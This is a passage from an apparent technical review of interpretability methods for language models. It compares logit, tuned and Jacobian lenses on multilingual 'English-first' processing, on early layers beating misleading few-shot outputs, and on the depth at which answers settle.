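| 1–40 | About 14 bits, nearly uniform | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
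| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the output vectors in general, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. Low energy means most of the state lies in directions with little effect on the readout.

The Northeastern course raises the possibility that the output matrix is biased toward English. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because Wendler and colleagues measured the probability of one particular English word. A general bias toward English would raise the probability of "river" and "table" as much as that of "flower", so the state must already encode something about flowers. The bias could explain why "flower" is more probable than 花 at a stage when the state encodes the concept but not yet the language.

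In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda proposes a specific form of this bias, in which English tokens may have longer output vectors because they are more common. A token's logit is the product of the normalized state's length, the token's output vector's length, and the cosine between the two vectors. In Llama 2 70B, the normalized states have a length of about 90, and the output vectors have an average length of 1.52 (standard deviation 0.23).

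Suppose a state has a cosine of 0.1 with the vectors for both words. The vector for 花 has the average length, and the vector for "flower" is one standard deviation longer. The logits are then

花: 90 × 0.1 × 1.52 ≈ 13.7

flower: 90 × 0.1 × 1.75 ≈ 15.8

The lens gives "flower" about eight times the probability of 花, although the hidden state points equally toward both tokens' vectors. An ordinary difference in vector length could therefore determine which language appears to dominate.

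It's uncertain whether English tokens have longer output vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with lower generation probabilities tend to have longer output vectors, the opposite of what Nanda's argument requires. Lopardo and colleagues found that length rose with frequency and then fell. Frequency is therefore a poor guide to length, and it would be better to rescale all output vectors to the same length and decode the states again.

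The readout switches to Chinese in the last ten layers. The output vectors are the same at every layer, so their lengths alone can't explain the switch. The later layers must change the state in a way that favors Chinese.

Tokenization also affects the result. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English, whereas for the other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when the target language has its own tokens.

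The tuned lens is no use as a control here, and Wendler and colleagues rejected it because its training would teach it to map an English-like state directly to the Chinese answer, much as it showed "red" in place of "Mars". The Jacobian lens doesn't have this problem, and the multilingual result was one of the two that clearly replicated with it on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda's team used the Chinese word for each concept as a baseline. However, Nanda cautions that the English and foreign words for a concept probably have similar vectors, so intervening on the English direction may also move the foreign one.

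*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compared the logit lens with activation patching. In its English-to-Norwegian Nynorsk examples, English function words held 1.2% of the lens's probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% through layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Patching gave mostly the same starting layers for these changes. Since patching measures the effect on the model's output, the agreement suggests that the English phase isn't just an artifact of decoding too early. But English was also the starting language in these examples, so the prompt may have caused some of the English phase. The translation prompts of Wendler and colleagues avoid that problem.

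Other work suggests that the shared stage doesn't have to be English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even in models without a dominant language. Intervening on a small set of features in the final layers could also change the output language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, and found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onward. It found many Chinese tokens in Qwen-3 and Swallow.

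The choice of layers can limit what such studies show. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) examined only the last ten layers, where non-Latin words appear as legible fragments in Latin letters, on the grounds that earlier readouts are poorly calibrated. That precaution is sensible, but researchers who select layers where the expected tokens are visible can't use those layers to find out where the pattern begins.

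Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English output vectors than to those of other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English. The later interventions support a stage shared across languages, followed by a late choice of language. The bias toward English seems real in Llama 2, but its size is uncertain until someone separates the effect of the output vectors' direction from that of their length. The popular claim that multilingual models think in English goes beyond this evidence.

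### Do later layers overturn correct answers?

Halawi and colleagues reported in 2023 that misleading prompts can make a model's final answer worse than the answer decoded from an earlier layer. They used few-shot prompts, which put several solved examples before the question, and gave examples with wrong solutions. Predictions decoded from earlier layers with the logit lens were often less affected by these errors than the final output.

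The logit lens works too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for this experiment, so Belrose and colleagues repeated it with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. They show results for SICK, used here to test whether one sentence follows from another. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy in all three models peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance at the last layer. The task has three possible labels, so the peak is only slightly better than guessing.

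A readout that ignores the state can't produce this peak, because it would answer every question the same way and score at chance. The lens's training objective doesn't obviously favor the result either, because the final output is no better than guessing in this case.

However, the lens learned its maps from ordinary text, where solved examples are mostly correct. It may have learned to turn an early representation of two sentences into the label that would normally follow. In that case, the early layer contains the information needed for the right answer, but the lens derives the answer from it. The later layers would then be following the wrong examples without overturning any answer the model had already reached.

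Picking the layer with the highest accuracy could also inflate the peak. Among a few dozen layers, the best one will often beat the last one by luck, especially when the last one is at chance. Belrose and colleagues found the same early peak in all three models, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half would give a fairer estimate of the peak's size.

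The tuned-lens results make it unlikely that the original finding was a peculiarity of the logit lens. They show that, at least on some tasks, early states can support better answers than the model finally gives. Showing that the model had already settled on those answers would require intervening on the later layers, which this replication didn't do. The replication isn't fully independent, since Danny Halawi is an author of both papers. It is also limited to three models, the largest of which has only 2.7 billion parameters.

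### Do answers settle at a measurable depth?

If a model reaches its final answer before the last layer, the depth where this happens could measure how hard the question is or show where to stop computing. The usual measure is prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer no longer changes.

Prediction depth depends on the lens as well as the model. If a lens can't decode anything before layer 20, most answers will seem to settle at layer 20 or later. If its earlier readouts favor one answer, questions with that answer will seem to settle immediately. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found such preferences in Pythia-6.9B. In the middle layers, the readouts favored option A on multiple-choice questions. On sentiment questions, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer. Two equally hard questions could therefore get very different depths because one's answer is A and the other's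 is C.

In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested whether models take longer to settle on uncertain answers. They applied tuned lenses to five models and 11 sets of multiple-choice questions, and compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. They used wrong answers as a rough substitute for uncertain ones, though a model can be confident and wrong.

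The probability of the final answer jumped at nearly the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it ended lower for wrong answers. Wrong answers settled slightly later. Of the 85 correlations between wrongness and prediction depth in the paper's results, 81 (95%) are positive, but 58 (68%) are below 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. At a correlation of 0.3, depth accounts for 9% of the variance in wrongness. (The paper's text gives different shares, with 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.)

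The consistent sign suggests a real but small effect. The shared jump is harder to interpret. We would expect it if each model determines its answer at a fixed depth, but also if each lens only starts to work at a fixed depth. Comparing right and wrong answers can't distinguish these explanations.

The patching experiment with sentiment and multiple-choice questions is a partial check on the tuned lens, because its outcome doesn't depend on a lens. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, copied states began to determine the type of answer at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed this change too late. It ranked near misses, such as "neutral" for a question that allows only "positive" or "negative", among the valid options. In three of the four models, patching therefore supports the lens's estimate of when the valid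 options become available, but not of when the model chooses between them.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) investigated whether open models can explain the behavior of closed ones. They ran 500 yes/no questions from BoolQ through five open models and decoded the difference between the logits of "true" and "false" at every layer. Comparing questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose correct answer is "false" mostly cancels a constant that favors "true", because the constant affects both groups about equally.

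The two groups separated almost entirely in the second half of the network, most clearly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. But the KL divergence between the full readout and the final output fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. The readout can therefore favor the right answer long before the full distribution is close to the final output, so claims about depth need to specify which of these they describe.

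Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from the prompts. The hidden state at the answer position changed substantially within the first tenth of the layers, and the size of the change then stayed roughly constant. The effect on the difference between "true" and "false" was small in the first half of the network, then grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of the layers. The change in the state became better aligned with the direction that separates the two words.

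The models also didn't begin to agree on which sentences mattered until the second half of their depth. The squared correlation between two models' effects stayed below about 0.08 for the first 55% of the depth and reached about 0.40 at the end. For random directions, it also rose late, to about 0.11, so roughly a quarter of the final agreement isn't specific to the answer.

A logit lens would also show a late rise if the middle layers encoded the answer in directions that the output matrix can't decode. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no significant difference between the two types of lens. They trained the tuned lenses on other BoolQ questions, which should have made it easier to find the answer in earlier layers. However, the check used one random seed and only some of the layers. The tuned lenses also started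 as identity maps, so if training hardly changed them, they would have agreed with the logit lens anyway.

There is reasonable evidence that answers to factual questions become readable in the second half of the network, but weaker evidence that different parts of an answer become readable at different depths. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tracked factual answers in Pythia-6.9B and found that the first token of a three-token answer became the top-ranked token in the readout around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The paper infers that the first token needs the most computation. But once the model has written "New York", "City" is often predictable from those words alone, so part of the difference may reflect common phrases rather than the depth of factual recall.

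Exact layer numbers also depend on the lens. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) compared the logit and Jacobian lenses using a score called loudness, and the two lenses' scores for the same tokens had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.60. In GPT-OSS-20B, the logit lens's score peaked at layer 13 and declined earlier than the Jacobian lens's score. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the logit lens's score was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so its maximum at layer 2 carries no information about depth.
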